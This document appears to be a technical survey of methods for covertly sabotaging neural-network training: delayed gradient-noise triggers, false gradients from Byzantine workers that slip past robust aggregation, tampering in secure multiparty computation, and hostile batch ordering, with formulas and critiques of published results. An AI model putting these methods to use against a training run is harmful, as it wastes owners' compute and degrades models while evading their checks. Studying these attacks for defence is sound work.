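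Gradient clipping can make noise more harmful in a large model. In a model with a billion parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter has a norm of about 32. If the true gradient has norm 1 and the clipping threshold is also 1, clipping shrinks the noisy gradient, including the useful part, to about 3 per cent of its length, so SGD learns about thirty times more slowly.

### Why Adam reacts differently

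Noise with mean zero leaves Adam's average gradient m correct on average, but squaring makes every error positive. The variance of the noise therefore adds directly to v. For a steady gradient g and noise of variance σ², the useful part of the update is

η g / √(g² + σ²)

If the noise is ten times the gradient, the useful part of each update falls to a tenth of its normal size. The random part settles at about 0.23η, more than twice the size of the useful part. With SGD, the useful part would stay at full size, but the random steps would be much larger. When the noise stops, v is about a hundred times too large, and the updates recover as slowly as they do after a tenfold drop in the gradient.

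Most of the evidence comes from differentially private training, in which developers deliberately add noise to limit the influence of any single training example on the model. *DP-AdamBC* (Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer, 2023) found that noise variance dominated v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, near the end of training on a text-classification task. Dividing by √v then divides every parameter's step by nearly the same constant, so Adam behaves like SGD with momentum and no longer gives normal-sized steps to parameters with small gradients. By the paper's formula, a parameter whose squared gradient is a tenth of the noise variance gets a step of 0.30 times the learning rate, while one whose squared gradient is ten times the noise variance gets 0.95 times, so no single change to the learning rate can restore both. (The paper's text gives 0.1 for the first, which does not match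 the formula.)

Tang and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the known noise variance from v, which raised final accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) uses the same correction and also describes the noise as dominating v under typical private settings. An owner can't apply this correction without knowing that someone is adding noise.

Once noise dominates v, Adam's effective learning rate is about η/σ, so the noise-floor formula gives a floor of roughly ησ/4 per parameter when that rate is small. Doubling the noise therefore doubles Adam's floor and halves its speed, whereas it quadruples SGD's floor without changing SGD's speed.

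Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) reached the same scaling by a more general route in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*. They proved it for an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and observed the same pattern with Adam on two text datasets. Their models were simple linear classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to large networks. SGD diverged when the noise was strong enough, while Adam only slowed down. When they retuned the settings for each noise level, the optimizers performed about equally well, but SGD's best learning rate fell in proportion to the noise, while Adam's hardly changed. Someone unaware of the sabotage would not retune, so they would be better off with Adam if the run were long enough.

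### How much noise training tolerates

Low-precision arithmetic is a good test because rounding adds error to every gradient. In *FP4 All the Way*, Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025) trained language models mostly with 4-bit numbers. For gradients they used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the error averages zero. Rounding to the nearest value creates a persistent bias, which their analysis shows is enough on its own to stop training from converging fully.

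Suppose that every direction has curvature h and that the noise has variance σ² in each of d parameters. Their expected change in loss per step then simplifies to

−η‖g‖² + ½η²h(‖g‖² + dσ²)

where g is the exact gradient. They place the critical point where the gradient norm equals √3 times σ√d, the typical length of the noise vector, and describe further progress below it as negligible. The formula is less severe. With the best learning rate for that noise level, three-quarters of the normal progress survives at the critical point. What the point marks is where a little extra noise does the most additional harm.

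If the learning rate stays at its best value for a noiseless run, two-thirds of the progress remains at that point. Progress reaches zero when the noise vector is as long as the gradient, and with longer noise the loss rises. This fits their simulation on a quadratic loss, in which training stalled at twice the critical noise and closely followed the noiseless run at half the critical noise. With a learning rate ten times lower, progress would not reach zero until the noise vector was about 4.4 times as long as the gradient.

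Real networks tolerate more noise than this, because most directions are much flatter than the sharpest ones and noise does little harm where the loss is flat. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues cite measurements from several tasks in which the squared gradient norm was at most hundreds of times the noise variance of a single parameter. In a network with millions of parameters, the whole noise vector is then far longer than the gradient, and such networks still learn. The batch noise already present in the run is a more practical yardstick. Injected noise changes little when it is well below that level but more than doubles the floor when it is above it.

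At the noise levels Chmiel and colleagues tested, low-precision gradients did small, reversible damage. When they switched a 60-million-parameter language model to more precise gradients at step 1,000, the ratio of gradient to noise rose above √3, and the gap in loss to a full-precision run closed at once. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 4-bit arithmetic on up to 200 billion tokens. It finished with a slightly higher loss than the standard run, but a short final phase with more precise gradients removed the difference.

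Rounding error can also grow with the gradient. If the loss is ½hθ², this kind of noise multiplies the gradient by 1 + ζ, where ζ has mean zero and variance s². Unlike noise of fixed size, it leaves no floor under the loss, because it vanishes at the minimum. It does lower the largest stable learning rate, from 2/h to 2/(h(1 + s²)). *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) uses a model of this type to explain instabilities in low-precision training. The estimated relative error fell early in training and later rose, so noise that a run tolerates at first can cause problems later.

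### Noise that helps, and noise added for privacy

Extra noise in the gradients can improve a model, so a saboteur who adds too little could help the model instead of harming it. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that small or moderately large batches, which give noisier gradients, could clearly beat very large ones on test data, even when both runs had the same number of steps and the large batches reached a lower training loss. They tuned the settings carefully for each batch size, which answers the usual suspicion that the large-batch runs were badly tuned. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, deliberately increased the noise while keeping the batch size and learning rate the same. Test results improved, provided the noise was not too large.

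The generalisation benefit of gradient noise seems to depend on repeated data. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) studied training on image and language data in which the model sees each example only once, as is common in language-model pretraining. Small batches did not improve generalisation there, and their only advantage was that each step took less computation. A model that never revisits an example has little chance to memorise it, so there is little overfitting for noise to prevent. Injected noise therefore hinders single-pass training with no evident benefit.

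Differentially private training shows how large amounts of noise affect learning when developers know about it. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each example's gradient, averages the results over the batch and adds normally distributed noise. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 778 million parameters without noise and at 18 noise levels. They measured noise by its standard deviation in the averaged gradient, which falls as the batch grows. For a fixed computing budget, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one, because so much of the computation went into larger batches. The best learning rate fell only gradually as the noise rose. Additional computation sometimes improved the model almost not at all unless the developers also had more data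 or accepted weaker privacy.

The largest published example when it appeared was VaultGemma, a Google language model with a billion parameters (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). Its training used batches of about 518,000 text sequences, limited the length of each example's gradient to C, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.614 C per parameter to the sum over the batch. After averaging, the noise vector is only about 4 per cent as long as C. With a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19 times as long as C. A saboteur's victim has no reason to enlarge the batch to offset the noise.

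Even with such batches, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 per cent for the ordinary model Gemma 3 1B. On ARC-E, a set of easy science questions, it scored 52 per cent against 71. Sinha and colleagues put its usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier, but they detected no memorised training text in its output. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap in factual accuracy: VaultGemma averaged 43.2 per cent on AI topics and 39.5 per cent on science, against 51.9 and 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. The two models differ in generation and training recipe, so noise may not account for the whole difference.

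## Waiting until training is under way before interfering

A saboteur can alter the training code so that it runs normally for days and starts changing gradients or updates only at a later step, called the activation point.

Waiting helps the saboteur because the obvious time to check a new run is near its start. The owner may train for a few hundred steps and compare the loss with earlier runs, but a test that ends before the activation point will show nothing wrong. By the time the interference begins, the owner has paid for much of the computing. The owner is also likely to blame a small drop in performance late in the run on poor settings. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the owner could hardly attribute it to an attack without a controlled comparison run, which means paying for the training twice.

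The delay also has a disadvantage for the saboteur, because it leaves the owner with less training to repeat. If interference starts 87 per cent of the way through a run, every checkpoint before that point is sound, and an owner who discovers the problem can repeat just the last 13 per cent of the work, compared with 95 per cent if interference starts at 5 per cent.

### The trigger and the noise formula

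Rahaman and colleagues designed their sabotage method to activate late in training. They assume an attacker who can alter the training code, for example through a compromised extension, but does not know the model, data or settings and never sees the test accuracy. The sabotage code therefore has to estimate the run's progress from the gradients alone.

It records the gradient norm ‖gₜ‖ in each epoch t. It skips the first ten epochs, because random starting parameters can produce unusually large gradients, and then keeps the highest norm so far, ‖g‖max. The attack activates in the first epoch in which

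‖gₜ‖ < τ ‖g‖max

Here τ is a fraction that the attacker sets in advance. The idea is that gradients shrink as a model approaches a minimum of the loss, so a low norm means that training has nearly converged. From then until the end of the run, the code adds noise to the gradient of every batch:

g̃ₜ = gₜ + εₜ, with εₜ ~ N(0, σₜ² I)
σₜ = α φₜ √Var(gₜ)
φₜ = 1 − ‖gₜ‖ / ‖g‖max

The optimizer receives the altered gradient g̃ₜ instead of the true batch gradient gₜ. The vector εₜ contains one random number for each parameter, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σₜ. Var(gₜ) is most naturally read as the variance across the gradient's entries, so its square root is their typical spread. The factor φₜ is 0 when the norm is at its peak and approaches 1 as the norm approaches zero. The constant α, which the paper calls the damage budget, sets the overall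 strength.

If the gradient's entries have a spread of 0.0001 and the norm has fallen to 40 per cent of its peak, then φ = 0.6. With α = 50, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, which is 30 times the spread of the gradient's entries.

Rahaman and colleagues argue that the noise is indistinguishable from ordinary batch variation because α bounds the ratio of noise to signal. But in their main experiments they set α to 50 or 100, which allows a noise vector tens of times longer than the gradient. Noise that large ought to be visible in a log of gradient norms.

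They also describe the noise as reaching its maximum at full convergence, which is true only relative to the gradient. The spread of the entries is roughly proportional to the gradient norm, so if x is the norm as a fraction of its peak, σₜ is proportional to x(1 − x). The absolute noise is therefore largest at x = ½ and falls to zero with the gradient.

### Results on nine pairs of model and dataset

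Rahaman and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On the CIFAR datasets, they trained from scratch for 120 and 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by 10 twice. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned models already trained for the task, mostly for 30 epochs, on four-fifths of the dataset's validation images. All runs used SGD, with momentum 0.9 for CIFAR. They used three random seeds for each pair of model and dataset, and matched each attacked run with a clean run that had the same settings and seed.

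| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop (percentage points) | Activation epoch | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 104 of 120 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 104 of 120 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 91.8 | 2.5 ± 0.1 | 73 of 120 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.8 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 172 of 200 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 2.3 ± 0.1 | 172 of 200 | 100 |
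| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 70.8 | 2.9 ± 0.8 | 171 of 200 | 100 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.8 | 0.8 ± 0.2 | 17 of 30 | 100 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 69.6 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 32 of 60 | 50 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 67.2 | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 16 of 30 | 100 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the seeds. Accuracy fell in all nine pairs, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Activation came between 53 and 87 per cent of the way through training. The smallest drop, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, was no larger than the spread among its clean runs.

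VGG-16 lost the most accuracy on every dataset. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to its lack of skip connections, the shortcuts in a ResNet that let signals bypass some layers. They say skip connections carry cleaner gradients around the layers affected by the noise. However, the code adds the noise after the backward pass has finished, so within a step the noise never travels from one layer to another. Skip connections might still make a network less sensitive to disturbed parameters, but the experiments do not isolate that effect, because VGG-16 always had a higher α than the two ResNets, and on CIFAR-10 its noise started 31 epochs earlier.

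In the table, the deeper ResNet-50 resists the attack less well than ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets, where the attack activates at the same epoch for both networks. This contradicts the paper's claim that ResNet-50 resists better when the activation epochs match. On all three datasets, the ResNet with α = 100 lost more than the one with α = 50, so noise strength explains the pattern better than depth does.

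VGG-16 on ImageNet needed a different trigger because its gradient norm rose throughout training, and a rule based on a falling norm would not have worked. Rahaman and colleagues instead activated the noise when the loss stopped improving. This undercuts their claim that the norm ratio measures convergence for any architecture. They also used different values of τ and α for different model-dataset pairs, although their imagined attacker knows neither the model nor the dataset. An attacker with one fixed setting might do less damage or activate the noise at the wrong time.

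### Does a late start make the noise more harmful?

The results of Rahaman and colleagues fit poorly with their explanation that the noise does lasting damage because it starts after the final cut in the learning rate, when the remaining gradient is too weak to correct it. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the noise started at epoch 73, after the first cut at epoch 72 but well before the last at epoch 102. On ImageNet, it started at epoch 17 for ResNet-18 and epoch 16 for VGG-16, between cuts at epochs 15 and 25. These three pairs of model and dataset lost 1.6 points on average, against 1.5 for the five CIFAR pairs in which the noise started after the final cut. The comparison is rough because the noise continued to the end of training in every case, but it gives no sign that starting later did more harm.

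The explanation also assumes that the gradient has a fixed size. On the one-parameter loss ½hθ², the gradient grows as noise pushes θ away from the minimum. The resulting noise floor in the loss is ησ²/(2(2 − ηh)), where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, so lowering the learning rate η lowers the floor.

With h = 1 and ordinary batch noise of σ = 1, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the floor from 0.026 to 0.00025. Noise would have to be about ten times stronger to restore the old floor. Near a minimum the batch gradient consists mostly of batch error, so an α of 50 can inject noise close to 50 times as strong as the ordinary noise. At that strength the floor is 0.63, and at 100 times it is 2.5. A large α can therefore more than offset the low learning rate, which explains the damage without assuming a weak gradient.

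A low learning rate slows recovery once the noise has stopped. In the same example, the excess loss halves every 3.3 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and every 346 steps at 0.001. In a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, halving at the lower rate takes about 35,000 steps, far more than remain in most short runs. But the noise also moves the parameters less when the learning rate is low.

Another run in the same paper suggests that noise can do similar damage when it starts early. Rahaman and colleagues trained TinyNet, a very small classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, with the noise active from epoch 6 and α set to 5. Accuracy fell by 1.14 points, from 59.90 to 58.76 per cent, even though the multiplier was only a tenth or a twentieth of those in the main experiments. The network is too different from the others for a direct comparison, and the paper gives no spread across seeds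 for it. A proper test would need two runs that differ only in when the noise starts, and none of these results comes from such a pair.

They also don't establish the paper's claim that the damage is irreversible, because the noise ran until the end of training every time and the models had no chance to recover. Chmiel and colleagues' low-precision run did recover once its gradients became more precise, though its noise was much weaker.

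It is uncertain whether the method would work in language-model pretraining. The published version waits ten epochs before interfering, but pretraining often makes only one pass through the data. Most large language models also train with AdamW, which keeps the random steps at a nearly constant size once noise dominates. Raising α from 50 to 100 would therefore hardly enlarge those steps, though it would halve the useful part of each update. These predictions come from the update rules, not from experiments. Rahaman and colleagues tested sabotage only on image classifiers, mostly trained with SGD.

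### Early interference and recovery

Some kinds of interference clearly do more damage when they start early. One example is an attack that shrinks every update tenfold during part of a cosine learning-rate schedule that ends at zero. The first half of the schedule contains 82 per cent of the sum of all the learning rates, so an attack there removes about 74 per cent of the run's total step size. The last 13 per cent of the schedule contains only 0.4 per cent of the sum, so the same attack there removes almost nothing.

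Early damage can also outlast its cause. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures for varying numbers of epochs, then on sharp ones for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final model made many more errors than one trained only on sharp pictures, up to three times as many. They also moved a 40-epoch period of blur to different points in the run. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the rapid early learning, and had little or no effect late in training. They call the sensitive phase a critical learning period, by analogy with the development of sight in animals.

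To explain the effect, they measured the Fisher information, which indicates how strongly a model's outputs depend on its parameters. It rose quickly at the start of training and then declined, and sensitivity to blur closely followed this curve. When the blur was corrected early, the network shifted its important connections from the top layer back to the middle ones, but after a late correction their distribution hardly changed.

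The type of disturbance mattered as much as its timing. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, apparently because the network wrongly learns from blurred pictures that images contain no fine detail. Networks recovered quickly from upside-down pictures and from shuffled labels. Gradients that consistently point in a misleading direction may likewise do more lasting damage than random ones, but the analogy is loose because these experiments altered the training data, not the optimizer.

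Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with Adam and with a constant learning rate. Critical periods are not specific to image classifiers either. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports the same early sensitivity in networks that have two competing input pathways and are simple enough to analyse mathematically. The damage was worse in deeper networks.

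The damage is less permanent than the original experiments suggested. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the blur experiment with a ResNet-18 and again found a lasting loss. The learning rate fell by 3 per cent per epoch, so by the time the sharp pictures arrived, the network could make only small changes. When Pawlak reset the rate to its starting value of 0.1 at that point, the gap to an undisturbed run almost closed. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur widened the gap instead. The normal schedule would have had the rate at 0.054 or 0.030 by then, so this restart made the network's steps far smaller.

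Pawlak also found that random noise was not always milder than other disturbances. When the disturbance was severe, noisy pictures did less harm than blurred or coarsely pixelated ones, but at moderate strength, after 140 epochs, noise did the most harm of the three.

Disturbing the parameters directly also has different effects early and late in training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments on two identical networks trained with the same batch noise, one of which had its parameters nudged slightly at a chosen time. After an early nudge, the two could end up computing different functions, with a region of high loss on the straight line between them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes copies of a network trained on the same sequence of data up to a certain epoch and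 on different sequences afterwards. If the split came late enough, the finished copies lay in the same low-loss region. The split did not have to come very late in the run. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes earlier research as showing that training is unstable at first and later becomes stable to its own noise.

A model that ends up in a different region is not necessarily worse, since unsabotaged runs with different seeds diverge too. The finding matters more for late interference, because if later noise leaves a model in the same region, clean training at a suitable learning rate should be able to bring the loss back down. We don't know whether that holds for noise as strong as Rahaman and colleagues used, because the copies differed only in ordinary batch noise.

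Experiments on federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and a server combines their updates, seem at first to contradict the research on critical periods. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), some participants trained on false labels. When they did so only in the first 75 rounds, the shared model became worse at recognising the targeted class but recovered quickly afterwards. When they started at round 75 and continued, the damage remained in the final model, and its size depended mainly on how many malicious participants the server happened to select in the last few rounds.

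The difference comes largely from what follows the interference. Achille and colleagues let clean training follow the disturbance, so they measured the damage that remained afterwards. The late attackers in the federated experiments continued until training ended, so their most recent changes still affected the final model. The quick recovery from early false labels also agrees with Achille and colleagues' result for shuffled labels. In an extreme case of late interference, Rahaman and colleagues relabelled one cluster of training images during the last two epochs only, and the finished models assigned 96 to 100 per cent of the matching test images to the false class.

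An attacker can also wait too long. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) found that late poisoning did more damage than early poisoning on CIFAR-10, where the later clean rounds repaired the effects of an attack confined to the first 120 of 200 rounds. But the paper notes that poisoning usually needs several rounds to take effect, so an attack that begins just before the end does little damage.

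## Disturbing the updates without editing the optimizer

An unaltered optimizer can still produce harmful updates if someone controls its inputs. A machine in a distributed run can send false gradients, a data loader can serve genuine examples in a harmful order, and an operating system can deliver genuine gradients too late. Inspecting the optimizer's code would not reveal any of these attacks.

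### One false worker and the plain average

Large training runs divide each batch among many machines, called workers. Each worker computes the gradient on its share of the data and sends it to a server, which combines the gradients and makes one update. A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, whether through malice or a hardware fault. The name comes from a computer science problem in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

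The usual way to combine the gradients is to average them. Suppose that nine honest workers send g₁ to g₉ and that whoever controls the tenth wants the average to equal some vector u. The tenth worker sends

b = 10u − (g₁ + … + g₉)

and the average is exactly u. If the nine honest gradients all equal 1 for some parameter, a tenth value of −19 makes the average −1, and SGD takes a full-length step in the wrong direction. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no linear combination of the workers' gradients tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Giving a worker less weight only means that it has to send a larger false value.

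The saboteur does not need to see the honest gradients. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) assumed an attacker who knows the current parameters and can estimate the average honest gradient from a separate sample of similar data. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with false gradients making up 1 per cent of each batch. The best accuracy fell to about 10 per cent with both SGD and Adam, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, while an unattacked Adam run reached 67.1 per cent. Adam's division by √v does not prevent this attack because it rescales the average gradient without correcting its direction.

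### Robust aggregation rules

One worker among many can control a plain average only by sending a very large gradient, so robust aggregation rules limit the influence of outliers. Below, n is the number of workers and f is the number of Byzantine workers the owner wants to tolerate.

For each parameter separately, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values the workers sent. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With ten workers and f = 3, it averages the four values in the middle.

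Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which compares whole gradients instead of single entries. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) slightly adapts it, scoring each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f nearest gradients, including itself. Krum outputs the gradient with the lowest score. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several low-scoring gradients, which wastes less of the honest workers' computation. Krum takes a lot of computation for large models because the server needs the distance between every pair of gradients. With 100 workers and a billion parameters, the server computes 4,950 distances per step, each over a billion entries.

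*Fixing by Mixing* proves a guarantee for Krum whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. The squared distance between Krum's output and the average honest gradient is at most

6 (1 + f/(n − 2f)) × (mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average)

For ten workers and f = 3, the multiplier is 10.5, so the error can be 3.2 times the typical deviation of an honest worker. In neural networks, batch noise is often larger than the gradient, so an error within this bound can still make the update increase the loss.

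Centred clipping with momentum tackles the honest spread directly. Each worker sends a running average mᵢ of its recent gradients, and the server keeps a reference vector v, usually its previous output. The new output is

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

No worker can move the output by more than τ/n, however large a vector it sends. The running averages also bring the honest workers' vectors closer together. At β = 0.9, averaging independent batch errors reduces their standard deviation to 23 per cent of its original value, which makes a false gradient harder to pass off as an honest one.

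### Attacks within the honest spread

Two papers in 2019 described attacks on these defences using false gradients that are not outliers. *A Little Is Enough* makes small changes to many parameters, and claims to have evaded every defence then available. The false workers all send ḡ − zσ, where ḡ is their estimate of the average honest gradient, σ is the standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, and z is a small number. The shift has the same sign at every step, so it does not average out.

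*Fall of Empires* (2019) introduces inner-product manipulation, in which the false workers send −εḡ, a shortened and reversed copy of the average. They aim to make the inner product between the true gradient and the server's output negative, so that the update points in a direction that increases the loss. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) tests defences against this attack with ε = 0.1 and against the small-shift attack with z = 1.

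Suppose three of ten workers are false and the true gradient is 1 for every parameter. The seven honest workers send −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, with the values assigned to workers at random for each parameter. For centred clipping, v starts at the true gradient and τ equals the distance of an honest gradient from the mean. The table gives each rule's output per parameter, which would ideally be 1.

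| Each false worker sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Centred clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −100 (crude lie) | −29.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 on average | 0.7 |
| 0 (small shift, z = 1) | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −0.1 (reversed copy, ε = 0.1) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Krum rejects the crude lie but selects a false gradient in both other cases. It scores each gradient by its distance from other gradients and selects the one with the lowest score. The mean squared distance between two honest gradients is 2.33 per parameter, because each contains its own random error. A false gradient of 0 contains no random error, so its distance from each honest gradient is only 2. The distance between any two of the three false gradients is zero. As a result, a false gradient scores 8 per parameter and an honest one 13.

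The plain average does better than the median, trimmed mean or Krum against the two subtle attacks. Robust rules like these limit the worst-case damage, but they can make a mild attack more harmful than it would be under averaging.

The median keeps the right sign in this example only because the honest values do not vary too much. *Fall of Empires* gives a smaller example where the median fails. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two false ones send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. The same paper proves that the reversed copy defeats Krum when honest workers outnumber false ones by exactly three and there are more than 20 honest workers at ε = 1, or more than 884 at ε = 0.1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the example with ten workers shows.

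Centred clipping gives 0.7 in all three rows, but only on the first step. If the crude lie continues while the true gradient stays at 1, the reference vector moves with each output until it settles at about 0.53.

Momentum helps more. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation among honest workers falls to 0.23, so the small shift becomes 0.77 instead of 0, and even Krum outputs 0.77. The reversed copy of −0.1 lies well outside the honest group, and Krum rejects it. This benefit depends on the honest workers' gradients differing only by random error. If the workers hold different kinds of data, averaging over time does not remove the differences between their gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem that robust averaging cannot reduce the error below a certain level, which grows with the differences in the data and the size of the model.

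Experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues show the same weakness in MultiKrum. They set it to tolerate 10 per cent false gradients and trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with SGD. The defence worked against an attack designed to reverse the average, with accuracy at 65.1 per cent when 1 per cent of gradients were false and 63.2 per cent when 5 per cent were. The small shift reduced accuracy to 41.7 and 15.0 per cent at the same levels of false gradients, although both levels were within the tolerance. Bouaziz and colleagues recalculated z at every step, which made the attack stronger than one with a fixed z.

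### Untrusted participants in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working out what the older rules can guarantee. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) revisits MultiKrum nine years after Krum appeared and looks for an optimal definition of robustness.

Robust aggregation would be most useful where strangers supply the machines, as in attempts to train language models over the internet. Slow connections encourage each participant to take many steps alone and then send the total change in the parameters. The server can apply the same rules to these changes, but small differences between participants can accumulate over many steps, and the more the honest changes differ, the more room an attacker has. The experiments above used small image classifiers and frequent exchanges, so they are weak evidence about decentralised language-model training. A project can also recompute a sample of each participant's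 work.

Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations train a model on pooled data without any single server being able to read the data, parameters or gradients. Each server holds only random-looking shares of them. Many of these systems assume that every server follows the protocol. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks by a server that deviates from it.

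In nearly all such protocols, a dishonest server can add any constant to the result of a multiplication without seeing the numbers multiplied. Each weight's gradient comes from a multiplication, so the server can shift the gradient by any fixed vector. It can also force every ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, to output zero, which removes nearly all of an example's gradient.

The saboteur has to choose the shift without knowing the model's parameters. Jagielski and colleagues calculated one using a model they had trained on separate data. It cut the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 83.6 to 71.7 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and from 60.5 to 56.5 per cent on a second dataset. The shift was small, and they expect a larger one to do more damage. The method works poorly on neural networks, because two networks can compute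 the same function with very different parameters.

An attacker can set gradients to zero without such knowledge. Jagielski and colleagues simulated this with census data from five US states, removing the gradients of California's examples from a neural network's training. Accuracy fell from 75 to 71.4 per cent for California and from 76 to 73.1 per cent on average for the other states. All these experiments simulated the protocol on ordinary computers, without encryption. A protocol that enforces correct behaviour would prevent such tampering, but it requires more computation and communication.

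### Genuine examples in a hostile order

SGD relies on random batches, but someone who controls the data loader, the file system or the storage can make them non-random. In the attacks of Shumailov and colleagues, every gradient is correct for its batch, and the sequence of batches causes the harm.

Two steps are enough to see why order matters. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting point, and let H₂ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch 2. The first step moves the parameters by −ηg₁. At the new point the gradient of batch 2 is approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so after both steps the total movement is

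−η(g₁ + g₂) + η² H₂ g₁

If batch 2 comes first, the last term becomes η²H₁g₂. Shumailov and colleagues extend this to an epoch of N batches:

θ_{N+1} = θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} Hⱼ gₖ + O(N³η³)

Changing the order of the batches doesn't affect the term in η, but it does affect the term in η², which depends on which batches came earlier. A saboteur can choose an order that makes the η² term oppose the true gradient.

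Batch order can have a large effect over a whole epoch. Suppose that 50 batches have the loss ½(θ − 1)² and 50 have the loss ½(θ + 1)², so the best value for the full dataset is θ = 0. Training starts there with a learning rate of 0.1. If the two kinds alternate, θ never moves more than 0.1 from the optimum. If all the batches of the first kind come first, θ climbs to 0.995, and the other 50 then pull it down to −0.99, so the first 50 have almost no influence on the final value. With a learning rate of 0.001, the same order does almost no harm, because θ ends at −0.002.

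Shumailov and colleagues assumed a saboteur who knows neither the model nor the dataset in advance. During the first epoch, the hostile data loader passes the data on normally, stores it and trains a small substitute model on the same batches. It then ranks the data by the substitute's loss and serves it in rising order, in falling order or alternating between high and low loss. The loader either reorders whole batches or moves examples between batches. The table shows the range of test accuracies across four orderings.

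| Dataset | Random order (%) | Complete batches reordered (%) | Examples moved between batches (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 26.1–31.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 18.0–31.4 |
| AG News (text) | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 56.5–89.2 |

Moving examples between batches does more damage than reordering whole batches because it makes each batch unrepresentative, while a reordered batch is still a random sample. The last column overstates how well the attacked models did, because it gives each run's best result, which always came from the first epoch, before the attack started. Afterwards, the image classifiers did about as well as guessing.

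Reordering complete batches lowered the image classifiers' test accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points. The range given in the paper's text, zero to 15 per cent, does not match its own results for CIFAR-100. Training accuracy stayed above 99 per cent, so the models still fitted the training data but did worse on new data. The text classifier lost almost no accuracy.

A single hostile epoch also did lasting damage. When Shumailov and colleagues ordered batches by rising loss during epoch 10 only, accuracy at epoch 100 was still 3 per cent lower. Batches that each contained only one class did the most harm, undoing much of the learning so far. In their preprint, Shumailov and colleagues claimed that the effects lasted hundreds of epochs, but in the published version they claim more than 90.

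The learning rate may explain part of the damage. The main CIFAR-10 runs used Adam at a rate of 0.1, a hundred times its default, and the order-dependent term grows with the square of the rate. Shumailov and colleagues found that the attacks need a sufficiently high learning rate. They recommend that developers be able to show the source of the randomness in their batches.

### Updates that arrive late

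In asynchronous SGD, many threads share one copy of the parameters. Each thread reads them, computes a gradient and writes its update without waiting for the others. Other threads have usually changed the parameters by then, so the gradient is slightly out of date. Training still works if the delays are short.

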